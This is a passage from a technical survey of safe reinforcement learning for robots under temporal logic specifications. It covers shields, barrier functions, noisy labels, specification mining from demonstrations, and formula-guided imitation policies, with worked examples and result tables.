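In small environments, both learning modes met the safety target in almost all cases after far less training than the theorem requires. The exceptions were mostly in the larger environments. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared the exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier shield for known probabilities in which the learner assigns a risk budget to each possible next state. The table shows the average return, with the share of safe runs in brackets:

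| Environment | Safety target | RECREG, exact mode | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 (0.951) | −26.0 (0.990) |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 (1.000) | 0.933 (0.978) |
| Coloured bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 (0.997) | 19.0 (0.985) |
| Small Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 (0.997) | 0.966 (0.993) |

Both methods met the targets to within measurement error, and RECREG had the higher return each time. In theory, risk budgets should lose less reward than fixed allowances, but they require the learner to choose a budget for every next state as well as an action. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute ProbShield's lower returns to this larger set of choices. The learner may therefore fail to find the best safe policy even when the shield permits it.

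For camera-like inputs, a neural network that predicts future observations and violations replaces the table of states. On Seaquest, this version scored higher than the other methods and had few violations. The guarantees hold for this version only if the network's predictions are accurate enough, which nobody has proved. Similarly, the proof for ACQL's learned safety constraint covers only finite tables, but ACQL uses neural networks.

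### Planning with a learned model

A robot can also use a learned model to choose its actions. Model predictive control searches for a sequence of actions that scores well in the model, carries out the first action, observes the result and searches again. Kapoor and colleagues (2020) use this method in a planner whose objective comes from an STL formula. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the planner's learned model is deterministic, and its tasks were mobile robot navigation and reaching goals with a robot arm.

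The predicted trajectory may be inaccurate even though the formula is exact. Suppose the best plan passes 0.2 m outside zone c and the prediction error can grow by 1 cm per step. After 30 steps the error can reach 0.3 m, so the robot could enter the zone even though the plan satisfies the formula. Frequent replanning reduces the error because each new plan starts from the robot's observed state, but it does not provide an advance bound on it. A deterministic model also gives no estimate of its uncertainty, so the planner cannot distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

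Liu and colleagues (2023) also learned a deterministic model, but used a recurrent network as the policy so that it could retain the history that LTL objectives depend on. Manganaris and colleagues note that Liu's team deployed the method on a real robot.

### Barrier functions

With a barrier function, one can prove that a robot will always stay safe by checking only single steps. The function assigns a number h(x) to each state x, with negative numbers for all unsafe states. Whenever h(x) ≥ 0, the controller's next action must lead to a state where h is again at least 0, so a robot that starts with h ≥ 0 never reaches an unsafe state. The proof doesn't require searching through long trajectories, but it must check the condition for every state with h ≥ 0.

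Suppose that a robot drives straight towards zone c at speed v and can brake at 1 m/s². The distance d to the zone is not a suitable barrier function, because a robot half a metre away at 2 m/s cannot stop in time. A better choice is

h = d − v²/2,

the distance left after the robot has braked to a stop. At 2 m/s, the robot needs 2 m, so h = 1 when it is 3 m from the zone. Full braking keeps h constant, so a controller that brakes whenever h reaches 0 never enters the zone, if it reacts without delay.

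How well the barrier works depends on how accurate the braking model is. If the floor is wet and the robot can decelerate at only 0.8 m/s², it needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. If the controller starts braking 2 m from the zone, the robot stops half a metre inside it. With a learned model, the designer therefore needs a limit on the model's error and must make the robot brake earlier to allow for it.

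Cohen and Belta (2021) combined barrier functions with a temporal logic task. According to Manganaris and colleagues, Cohen and Belta split the task into a series of optimal control problems and solved each with model-based reinforcement learning. The state of the task's automaton determines which solution controls the robot. The learned models and value functions help construct barrier functions that certify the controller's safety.

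A value function often measures the remaining cost of reaching a goal. If the controller lowers this cost at every step, the robot can never move to a state with a higher cost than its starting state. If all the states below that cost are safe, the value function also serves as a barrier function. The method divides the proof into the same parts as the task, so no single barrier function has to cover the whole formula. Cohen and Belta tested the method on mobile robot navigation, a much simpler problem than contact between an arm and an object.

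### Policies written as programs

A policy is easier to verify if it is a short program instead of a neural network. Bastani and colleagues (2018) therefore first trained a network and then extracted a simpler policy from it. Their algorithm records which actions the network chooses in many states and fits a program-like policy, such as a decision tree, to those choices. A tree with a few dozen branches has far fewer cases to check than a network with thousands of units. But a proof about the tree does not apply to the network, because the two can choose different actions in the same state.

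Zhu and colleagues (2019) used counterexample-guided synthesis, which Zhou and Li had already applied to learning from demonstrations. As Manganaris and colleagues describe it, an algorithm writes a program that imitates the network, then refines the program whenever the verifier finds a counterexample to its safety.

For the braking robot, the first program might be "brake if the zone is less than 2 m away". The verifier finds a counterexample at 2.5 m/s, where the robot needs 3.1 m to stop. Random testing might never have tried that speed. The next program might brake when d falls below v²/2, which the verifier can prove safe with the barrier function above.

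After the proof, the network can still control the robot as long as its next action keeps the robot in the region where the program is provably safe. Otherwise, the program takes over. The verified program thus serves as a shield, like the backup controller in Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian process method. Like that method, this approach depends on a model, because the verifier needs one to prove anything about the program and the shield needs one to predict the effect of the network's next action.

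Later work removed the need for a teacher. Qiu and Zhu (2022) trained programs directly with policy gradients, the usual way to train neural policies. Cui and colleagues (2024) searched a tree of possible programs, guided by the rewards found so far. They designed this search for long tasks with rare rewards, where a teacher network might never learn enough to be worth copying.

Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have applied programmatic policies only to environments such as grid worlds, cars and quadrotors moving in two dimensions, and simulated walking robots, and they describe more complex environments as a remaining challenge. A rule such as "brake when d falls below v²/2" also needs the distance d and speed v as inputs, and a robot that sees through a camera must first estimate both from images.

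## Partial observability and unreliable labels

A robot that works from camera images can fail for three reasons that are easy to confuse. It may not see everything that matters, such as a person behind a shelf. It may misread what it sees, so that its detector reports zone c where there is only floor. Or it may read everything correctly but be unable to satisfy the formula, because every path to the dock crosses zone c. Memory helps with the hidden person, and a model of the detector's errors helps with the misreading, but the blocked dock requires a different objective.

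### Hidden state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds to an MDP a set of observations and a probability ω(o | s) of observing o in state s. The policy receives only the observations and actions so far, not the state. This history determines a belief b, which gives the probability of each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o | s′) Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s),

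scaled so that the values add up to 1. Suppose the shelf that the robot needs is equally likely to be in the north or the south aisle, and a glimpse from the hall gives the right answer 80% of the time. One glimpse that suggests north raises the belief in north to 0.8. A second, independent one raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94.

The automaton's memory does not replace this kind of memory. If the robot drives down the north aisle and finds no shelf, the automaton stays in "a needed", because nothing the formula mentions has happened. When the robot returns to the hall, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current view and the automaton's state will send it north again. The robot also needs the automaton's memory, so its belief must cover pairs of environment state and automaton state.

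Partial observability also makes the underlying problem much harder. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite POMDP, whether some policy reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This is true even for a formula as simple as F b, and even when all the probabilities are known, which they may not be for a learner. But Chatterjee, Chmelík and Tracol showed in 2013 that if the policy may use only finite memory, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some policy satisfies an automaton-based specification with probability 1. A fixed deadline also makes the threshold question decidable, since it leaves finitely many deterministic policies to compare.

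In practice, designers often use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next and learns what to store in it. Li, Chen and colleagues note in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) that this works in principle for any POMDP but may be inefficient, because it ignores the task's known structure. In 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues instead learned a reward machine whose state helps predict what the robot will observe next. Such a machine could have a state for "the north aisle is empty", which the task automaton lacks. However, the learned machine can record only events that have a label.

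In one variant of SpecRLBench's Letter environment, Guo and colleagues let the robot see only the nearby part of the grid. Success fell and violations rose, even on formulas like those used in training. The labels were still exact, so mislabelling did not cause the decline. None of the methods used a policy network with recurrent layers, so the policies had no memory of letters that had left the robot's view. Testing the same policies with recurrent layers would show how far memory can restore performance.

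### What false alarms do to the automaton

Suppose the robot sees everything it needs, but its detector for zone c has a false alarm rate of 2% per step. A single report of c permanently moves the warehouse automaton to "failed". If the errors are independent, a safe run of 100 steps has no false alarm with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the automaton wrongly ends in "failed" in about 87% of such runs. Reducing that share to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

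False alarms can make the learned policy more dangerous. Suppose the detector raises a false alarm on 2% of safe steps, a safe detour takes 60 steps, and a shortcut takes 20 steps but enters the zone in 40% of runs. The detour finishes without an alarm with probability 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30 and the shortcut with probability at least 0.6 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.40, so training on the automaton's reward favors the shortcut.

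The designer could require three alarms in a row before the automaton reacts. If errors are independent, fewer than 0.1% of safe 100-step runs would then fail. But a reflective patch of floor that looks like zone c at one step will probably look like it at the next, and the filter does not help with such repeated errors.

### Random labels and wrong labels

*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019) replaces the fixed labelling function with a probability distribution over labels at each state, which the learner does not know in advance. *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of model with an automaton that has several accepting sets, which makes rewards more frequent. The paper proves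 that a policy with the highest expected return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

This model suits a world that is random, such as a crossing where a forklift is present on 10% of visits. The label varies between visits but is correct each time, and the robot should plan for that variation. The model suits detector errors less well, because the automaton still treats every false alarm as an entry into c. If the false alarm rate is 2% everywhere outside the zone, every policy eventually triggers an alarm. The probability that the detected labels satisfy G ¬c is then 0 for every policy, so maximising it cannot separate safe policies from dangerous ones.

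Li and colleagues distinguish the true label from the detector's output. During training, the reward comes from a reward machine that reads the true labels, which a simulator can supply. The policy receives only the detector's output, so it does not need the true labels after training. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states pair the environment's state with the machine's state. The choice of detector therefore does not change which behaviour is optimal, though it can change how quickly training finds it. Hiding the true labels can change the optimal behaviour under partial observability, but not when the robot observes the full state, because the states and actions determine the labels.

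They compare three ways to keep track of the machine's state:

- The naive method treats the detector's best guess as true and advances the machine.
- Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with the detector's probabilities.
- TDM uses a model that predicts the machine's state directly from the whole history.

In their example, a mining robot must dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. The robot estimates a 60% chance of gold in one cell that actually holds pyrite. The naive method counts the cell as gold, so the robot may deliver pyrite. Independent updating starts with a reasonable belief of 0.6, but if the robot digs there three times, the belief rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94 because the method treats each dig as a separate chance of finding gold.

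With an ideal detector, all three methods track the machine correctly when the robot observes the full state, but only TDM does so under partial observability. Training TDM's model requires the true labels, which are rarely available outside a simulator.

### Prob-IRM

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, do without both the true labels and a handwritten reward machine. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine and the policy together:

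1. It converts each detection into a probability with Bayes' rule. On a grid of 108 cells with two coffee machines, a sensor that is right 99% of the time gives only a 65% chance of coffee when it fires, because so many more cells have no coffee.
2. It samples ten definite label sequences from each recorded run.
3. ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for a small reward machine that explains most of these sequences. Rare sequences carry little weight, so ILASP can ignore them as noise.
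4. A policy trains on the robot's state and the belief over machine states. If that belief often disagrees with how runs actually end, ILASP learns a new machine.

The last step assumes that the system always knows whether a run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. A human supervisor could supply this information, but this assumption is a substantial exception to the noise in the rest of the setup.

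The main tests used a grid-world office and a continuous environment where the agent touches moving coloured balls. The sensor for the first required event had a confidence (the probability that a detection was correct) of 100%, 90% or 80%. The task with coffee and mail had two noisy sensors. The baselines were ISA, which learns a reward machine but assumes the labels are correct, and PPO with a recurrent network.

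| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee, or coffee and mail | Solved at every confidence | Good only with perfect labels | Not solved reliably |
| Visit four places in order | Solved at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | Good only with perfect labels | Not solved |
| Touch three balls, in either of two orderings | Solved at every confidence | Good only with perfect labels | Learned more slowly |
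| Touch four balls in order | Solved at every confidence | Failed even with perfect labels | Not solved |

Prob-IRM usually performed nearly as well as a version with a handcrafted reward machine. The recurrent network failed on the office tasks even with perfect labels, so label noise was not the main cause. Prob-IRM also received shaping rewards for partial progress, but on the coffee task its final performance was similar without them.

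For the coffee sensor described above, a confidence of 80% means an error in only about 0.5% of steps, a quarter of the rate in the warehouse example. Even so, performance at 80% began to fall when the robot had to visit four places and dropped sharply at five. The chance of recording a run without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task, so ILASP has fewer clean examples.

In a more realistic test, linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes supplied the labels. Their average F1 scores, which account for false alarms and missed detections and equal 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Both Prob-IRM and the handcrafted machine ended with suboptimal performance on the coffee task, so even a correct machine was not enough to overcome the classifiers' errors.

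Prob-IRM uses independent belief updating, so it also overcounts repeated evidence. If the robot stays in one cell, its belief that it has collected coffee can rise from 0.65 after one reading to 0.96 after three. Parac and colleagues report that this had little practical effect. But when they made all the relevant sensors noisy, small probabilities that the task was finished added up over an episode and could end it too early. This affected the handcrafted machine more than the learned one, and the handcrafted machine performed worse.

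The method is not guaranteed to converge, even with perfect labels. Parac and colleagues construct a case where it alternates forever between two wrong machines. They consider this unlikely in practice because the number of runs needed for each switch grows exponentially.

### What a proof covers when a network supplies the labels

If a learned perception model supplies the labels, the theorems about product MDPs apply to the detected labels, and a weaker guarantee carries over to the true ones. Let η be the probability that a run contains at least one wrong label. Then

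P(the run satisfies the formula) ≥ P(its detected labels satisfy the formula) − η,

because a run that passes only according to the detector must contain an error. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, η is at most ε times the number of steps. For 100 steps, ε = 0.0001 lowers the guarantee by at most 0.01, while ε = 0.02 gives a bound of 2, which is useless. For a task that never ends, no fixed ε above 0 gives a useful bound.

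Only a missed detection of c can hide a violation of G ¬c, and only a false report of the dock can make an unfinished F b look complete. A safety argument can therefore use the rate of missed detections alone, although false alarms still affect which policy the learner chooses, as in the shortcut example.

The classifier's error rate must also hold in the places the trained policy visits. A classifier may be wrong on only one test image in 1,000, but all the misclassified images might show the same pallet, painted like the dock. A robot that parks beside the pallet then receives the full reward every time. Training searches for high-reward behaviour, so it can lead the robot to the places where the classifier fails. Testing the classifier on a fixed set of images misses this, so the designer has to test it again on images from the trained policy's runs.

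Shields depend on perception in the same way. If the robot's estimate of its position is never off by more than 0.3 m, the designer can extend zone c by 0.3 m on every side and the proof still holds. Establishing such a limit for a network that estimates position from images is much harder than extending the zone.

### Tasks that cannot be fully satisfied

Even with perfect perception, the formula F b ∧ G ¬c has probability 0 under every policy if every route to the dock crosses zone c. Maximising this probability therefore does not favour a quick crossing over staying in the zone. Manganaris and colleagues credit Cai and colleagues (2021 and 2024) with removing the assumption that the formula is satisfiable. When it is not, the learner of Cai and colleagues searches for a policy that minimises violation.

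"Least violation" needs a definition, because an LTL formula only separates runs that satisfy it from runs that do not. Consider three options:

| Behaviour | Steps in c | Entries into c | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the zone in a straight line | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Cut across two corners of the zone | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | No |

Among the routes that deliver, cutting the corners is better if the designer counts steps in the zone, and crossing straight is better if the designer counts entries. The designer must also set a penalty for a missed delivery. If the penalty for each step in the zone is 1, the robot should cut the corners when the penalty for a missed delivery is 3 and stay out when it is 1. If people work in the zone, the designer can make "never enter c" a hard rule, and the robot then stays out however large the penalty for a missed delivery is.

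One way to build these penalties into training is to relax the product MDP. The learner gets extra actions that let the automaton read a different label from the true one, with a penalty for each changed proposition. In zone c, for example, the learner can incur a penalty of 1 per step for the automaton to read ∅ instead of {c}. The automaton then stays in its current state instead of moving to "failed", and the delivery still counts. If the original formula can be satisfied with probability 1, the lowest total penalty is 0, and a policy that achieves it satisfies the formula with probability 1.

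Unreliable labels distort these penalties. With a false alarm rate of 2%, a robot that never enters the zone still receives a penalty of about 1 for every 50 steps. A route that actually spends one step in the zone is then penalized less than a safe route that is more than about 50 steps longer.

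## Learning specifications and rewards from demonstrations

With the methods so far, someone has to write the formula and sometimes set penalties for breaking it. It is often easier to show a robot the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make recorded behaviour optimal. Specification mining, as Manganaris and colleagues define it, automatically generates formal specifications from past experience or informal descriptions of correct behaviour.

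Many different rewards and specifications can fit the same demonstrations. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, and the formula "true" holds on every run. Learning methods therefore need more information than the demonstrations provide. In some methods, a person also supplies a formula. In others, the algorithm infers the formula using assumptions about the demonstrator or answers to further questions.

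### A formula supplied with the demonstrations

Suppose in ten demonstrations of the warehouse delivery, the robot goes from the hall to the shelf, back to the hall, and then to the dock. Half of the moves out of the hall lead to the shelf and half to the dock. If the learned reward depends only on the robot's current location, the best-fitting policy chooses between the shelf and the dock with equal probability whenever the robot is in the hall, so it follows the demonstrated route in only a quarter of its runs.

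Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, avoid this by supplying a co-safe LTL formula and automatically generating reward features that encode it. *Automata Guided Reinforcement Learning With Demonstrations* (2018) describes their algorithm as maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which picks the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. The reward applies to the product MDP, so in the hall it can favour the shelf while a is needed and the dock while b is needed.

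### Learning with counterexamples

Zhou and Li supply a safety limit, such as "the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps is at most 20%". Manganaris and colleagues group their work with methods that use the product MDP, but the reward in it depends only on ordinary state features. The algorithm starts from a policy that already meets the limit, which may be as simple as staying put, and then repeats four steps:

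1. **Learn.** It chooses reward weights and computes the best policy for them.
2. **Check.** A model checker computes the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state.
3. **Add a counterexample.** If the probability is over the limit, a second tool finds unsafe runs that prove it. One unsafe run cannot refute a 20% limit, but three with probabilities 0.12, 0.06 and 0.05 can, because they add up to 0.23.
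4. **Relearn.** It chooses new weights that also steer the policy away from the stored counterexamples.

Let μ be the vector of total discounted features that a policy or a set of runs produces on average. The weights ω, a vector of length at most 1, maximise the smallest value of

k ω·(μ_expert − μ_safe) + (1 − k) ω·(μ_safe′ − μ_counterexample)

over the stored safe policies and counterexamples. With k = 1, this is ordinary imitation. The algorithm lowers k after each failed check, and after each success it resets k to 1 and tries to imitate more closely.

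Zhou and Li prove that the final policy meets the limit and matches the expert's features at least as well as the starting policy did. The guarantee about features is weak, because the final policy may also be one that keeps the robot still. The guarantee about the limit depends on the model. For a simulated cart that balances a pole, they built the model from samples, so the checker's probabilities apply to that model and not to the simulator itself. A state was unsafe if the pole leaned more than 20° while the cart was far off centre on the same side. All 2,000 demonstrations were safe and lasted the full 200 steps.

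| Limit on violations | Violation probability in the model | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0% | 8 |

The policy trained for the 10% limit also meets the 30% limit and balances for longer than the policy trained for the 30% limit, so the algorithm does not reliably find the best policy within a limit. It also slows down as the model grows, from about 1.4 seconds per iteration on a grid of 64 cells to nearly a minute on one of 4,096.

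### Scoring demonstrations

The methods above assume that the demonstrator is competent. *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses STL formulas to judge the demonstrations, so that bad ones become useful too. The user still writes the formulas, and the algorithm infers only the reward.

The user also states which requirements depend on which. In their grid worlds, reaching the goal depends on avoiding obstacles, and reaching it quickly depends on both. The algorithm turns these dependencies into weights of about 67% for avoiding obstacles, 24% for reaching the goal and 9% for speed. A demonstration's score is the weighted sum of its robustness values. If the demonstration satisfies every requirement, the algorithm spreads the score over the states it visited. If it breaks a safety rule, the algorithm penalizes only the states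 where it did so, because the rest of the route may be fine. The final reward adds up these state values across demonstrations, giving higher-ranked demonstrations more weight.

A version of Q-learning then trains the policy online, adding the safety robustness of the run so far to the reward at each step. Puranic and colleagues compare this to potential-based shaping, which adds the change in a potential and preserves the optimal policies. But their method adds the robustness score itself, so a robot with a positive safety margin could earn more reward by delaying its arrival at the goal.

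The method needed far fewer demonstrations than maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard algorithm without formulas:

| Environment | Standard algorithm | With STL formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| 8 × 8 frozen lake, a grid with holes | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

However, the formulas already specify the goal and the obstacles, which the standard algorithm has to infer from the data. The results in the table therefore mostly reflect how much information the user supplied by hand. Training on the formulas alone would show what the demonstrations add.

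### Inferring the formula

If nobody can write the formula, an engineer can try to infer it from demonstrations. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) points out that reading the task off a learned reward is not trivial, and infers the specification directly. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), search for an LTL formula and for the regions where its propositions hold. They tested the method on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor, which are much harder systems than a grid.

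A later paper on the method, *Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, proves that under mild assumptions the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. Successful demonstrations are enough to learn the regions, but learning the logical structure requires demonstrations that are also somewhat efficient. A visit to the shelf suggests that the task requires it only if the demonstrator avoids unnecessary travel, since a person who wanders may pass the shelf by accident.

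### Reward machines from an observed policy

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, work out what an observer could learn from perfect data. The observer sees states, actions and labels but no outcomes or rewards, whereas Prob-IRM, in the previous section, learned a machine from runs marked as successes or failures. The observer also knows the environment's transition probabilities, an upper limit on the machine's size, and exactly how likely the demonstrator is to take each action after each history of labels.

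If the demonstrator behaves differently in the same place after two histories, the method infers that the machine must be in different states after them. For example, a demonstrator in the hall heads for the shelf if they have not yet visited it, and for the dock if they have. A constraint solver finds the smallest machine that separates all such pairs of histories, and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then infers the rewards.

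Shehab and colleagues prove that if the environment has n states and the true machine has at most u, histories of length n × u² are enough to learn a machine that is "policy-equivalent" to the true one. This means that both machines lead to the same optimal behaviour in that environment. For a patrol of four rooms on a 16-cell grid, this length is 16 × 4² = 256, but in practice length 6 was enough to recover the machine exactly, apart from the names of its states.

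Policy-equivalent machines can still differ in ways that matter to an engineer. In one test, a robot had to stack blocks in arrangement a and then b without passing through a bad arrangement d. Once it had succeeded or failed, nothing it did could affect its later rewards, so it acted at random in both cases. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted this behaviour. With a limit of three states, the solver found a single machine, up to renaming. That machine has to use one state for both success and failure, because the other two are needed for the earlier stages. It reproduces the right behaviour in that environment but is not guaranteed to do so in another.

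The theorem also requires exact action probabilities, which no finite set of demonstrations provides. Shehab and colleagues leave for future work the question of how many demonstrations would be enough.

### A fixed order or any order

The ten demonstrations that visit the shelf (a) and then the dock (b) satisfy both F(a ∧ F b), "a, then b", and F a ∧ F b, "a and b in any order". Every run that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, so the only runs that can distinguish them are those that visit both places and make every visit to the dock before the first visit to the shelf. The simplest such run visits the dock and then the shelf.

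How strongly the ten runs suggest a required order depends on why the demonstrator visited the shelf first. If either order were acceptable and the demonstrator tossed a coin each time, all ten runs would start with the shelf with probability 1/1,024, so a required order would be by far the better explanation. But if the shelf is on the way to the dock, an efficient person would visit it first whether or not the order was required, and even ten thousand more demonstrations from the same starting point would not show which was true.

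A demonstration from a different starting point might show whether the task requires visiting the shelf before the dock. Suppose the robot starts 3 m from the dock and 9 m from the shelf, which are 8 m apart. Going to the dock first takes 11 m, and going to the shelf first takes 17 m. If the demonstrator cares about distance but chooses the longer route, they are probably following a required order. The most direct test is to show someone a run that visits the dock and then the shelf and ask whether it is acceptable, which requires no assumption about distance.

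### Distinguishing queries

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate this question. Their algorithm starts with a few labelled runs and lists every LTLf formula, up to a size limit, that is consistent with the labels. It takes the smallest as its hypothesis, picks another from the list and computes a run that satisfies only one of the two. A teacher labels the run as acceptable or not, and the algorithm discards every formula inconsistent with that label. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the algorithm discards the second without asking the teacher.

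If the true formula is within the size limit and the algorithm compares its hypothesis with every competing formula, it provably ends with a formula equivalent to the true one. It succeeded in all 180 trials on 36 formulas, including F(a ∧ F b). It needed an average of 16.2 labels when it could query any sequence of events and 12.5 when it could query only sequences possible in a given environment. Both figures include ten initial labels. The largest searches covered 5.1 million candidate formulas.

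The algorithm's success depends on choosing its questions carefully. When it compared its hypothesis with only three alternatives per round, it succeeded in 92 of 100 trials with free sequences but in only 40 of 80 with an environment. Across several versions of this shortcut, testing each learned formula on 60 random runs exposed all 44 wrong formulas learned from free sequences, but only 3 of the 135 wrong formulas learned in environments. A designer who checks an inferred formula against ordinary driving logs could easily miss a mistake similarly.

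Demonstrations cannot distinguish two specifications that hold on exactly the same possible runs. In a taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are equivalent in this way because delivery requires a pickup. The two delivery formulas would also be indistinguishable in the warehouse if the only way to the dock led past the shelf. The choice between them would matter once the robot moved to a building where it could reach the dock by another route.

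The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true formula and always answered correctly. A single wrong answer from a person would permanently remove the correct formula. The teacher can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of labels needed by up to 16%, but when the algorithm used wrong hints to discard candidates, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%. The tests also set the size limit one above the true formula's size. In one run with the limit set two above, the algorithm generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 GB of memory.

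### Readability and less data

Manganaris and colleagues expect formulas to reduce the data that offline learning needs, and describe rewards learned through specification mining as significantly more interpretable than neural network rewards. An engineer can read F a ∧ F b and notice that the order is missing, which would be very hard to see in a network's weights. But both delivery formulas are equally readable, so readability helps only if the reader already knows which one is right. Roy and Huang leave a study with human users to future work.

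Readability also depends on propositions with a clear meaning. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, not demonstrations, to learn the automaton from raw observations such as images, with no propositions supplied. Someone would still have to work out what the learned symbols stand for.

The evidence for both benefits comes mostly from grid worlds and classic control tasks, although Manganaris and colleagues report that the most recent work has reached two-dimensional navigation, simulated locomotion and autonomous driving. Chou and colleagues' work with an arm and a quadrotor is another exception. On a grid, a short formula can describe nearly everything that matters, so it is easy to greatly reduce the amount of data needed. For an arm handling a mug, the demonstrations also have to show how to grip it, which a formula over places and events does not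 describe.

### Requirements that never end

No finite set of demonstrations can establish the patrol specification GF a ∧ GF b. Suppose a guard robot's recordings each show ten rounds between the shelf and the dock. They fit both "patrol forever" and "do ten rounds and stop". Longer recordings would only increase the number of rounds in the second description. The safety rule G ¬c has the same problem, because demonstrations that never enter zone c also fit "stay out of c until the delivery is complete".

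Switching to a logic for finite runs does not solve this. In one of Roy and Huang's tests with a wrong hint, the target was GF a and the algorithm returned FG a. The two formulas differ on infinite runs, but on every non-empty finite run both mean that the run ends at the shelf, so no label on such a run could have corrected the mistake.

Shehab and colleagues recover a machine for an endless patrol from histories of limited length, but only because they assume a limit on the machine's size. A machine that counts ten rounds of two places needs about 20 states. If the designer allows at most four, the solver must represent the repeated rounds as a loop, which never ends. The learned machine therefore patrols forever because of the designer's size limit, not because of anything in the histories.

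## Steering imitation-learned policies with a formula

Demonstrations are more useful for learning movements than for inferring formulas. If an engineer or user supplies the formula, the demonstrations only have to show the robot how to move. The formula can then serve as a penalty during training, a correction while the policy generates actions, or an extra input to the policy. All three methods can make a run more likely to satisfy the formula, but none guarantees that it will.

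### Behaviour cloning, diffusion and flow matching

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. The simplest version minimises the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions, but this fails when demonstrators do different things in the same situation. If half of them drive round a pillar on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared error is to drive straight at the pillar.

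Diffusion policies avoid this by learning a distribution over actions. During training, the algorithm adds random noise to a demonstrated sequence of actions, and a network learns to remove it. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. The result resembles one of the demonstrated movements, left or right, and rarely their average. Most of these policies generate a "chunk" of perhaps 8 or 16 actions, execute some of it and then generate another.

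Flow matching learns a direction instead. For a demonstrated chunk A and a noise sample ε, training uses points on the straight line between them,

x_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1,

and the network learns to predict A − ε from x_τ, τ and the observation. To generate a chunk, the robot starts at a noise sample and follows the predicted direction. This can take very few steps. The policies in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* use two or four.

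Neither training objective includes a rule. If one recorded delivery in ten goes through zone c, a policy that copies the recordings well will also go through it about one time in ten.

### A penalty during training

The most direct remedy adds a term to the cloning loss:

total loss = cloning loss + λ × (penalty for violating the formula).

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) trained policies from demonstrations with a loss term of this kind. Training builds the formula into the network's weights, so it adds no computation when the robot acts. Changing the formula requires retraining, unless the network also receives the formula as an input.

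The two terms can pull in different directions, and a comparison in *Logic-VLA* measures the effect. The base policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on 3,000 simulated drone flights in ten virtual warehouses. Each flight has an instruction to visit regions in a given order. An STL formula adds a separate requirement on the drone's coordinates, such as staying below a certain height for a certain time. All versions except the base policy receive the formula as an input. These are the results for formulas that appeared in training:

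| Training | Satisfied the formula | Completed the task | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no formula | 41.3% | 90.5% | −0.35 |
| Copying runs that satisfy the formula | 61.7% | 87.2% | 0.49 |
| Copying, plus a robustness term | 76.2% | 68.5% | 1.62 |
| Copying, plus twice the robustness term | 78.8% | 45.0% | 2.33 |
| Copying, then learning from pairs of runs | 82.0% | 89.0% | 0.81 |

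Doubling the weight raised satisfaction by 2.6 percentage points but lowered task success by 23.5 points. The last column suggests that this happens because the term rewards a larger margin even after the drone has satisfied the formula, so the policy keeps moving away from the demonstrated route for no benefit. A penalty that stopped at zero robustness would remove this incentive, but the comparison does not include one.

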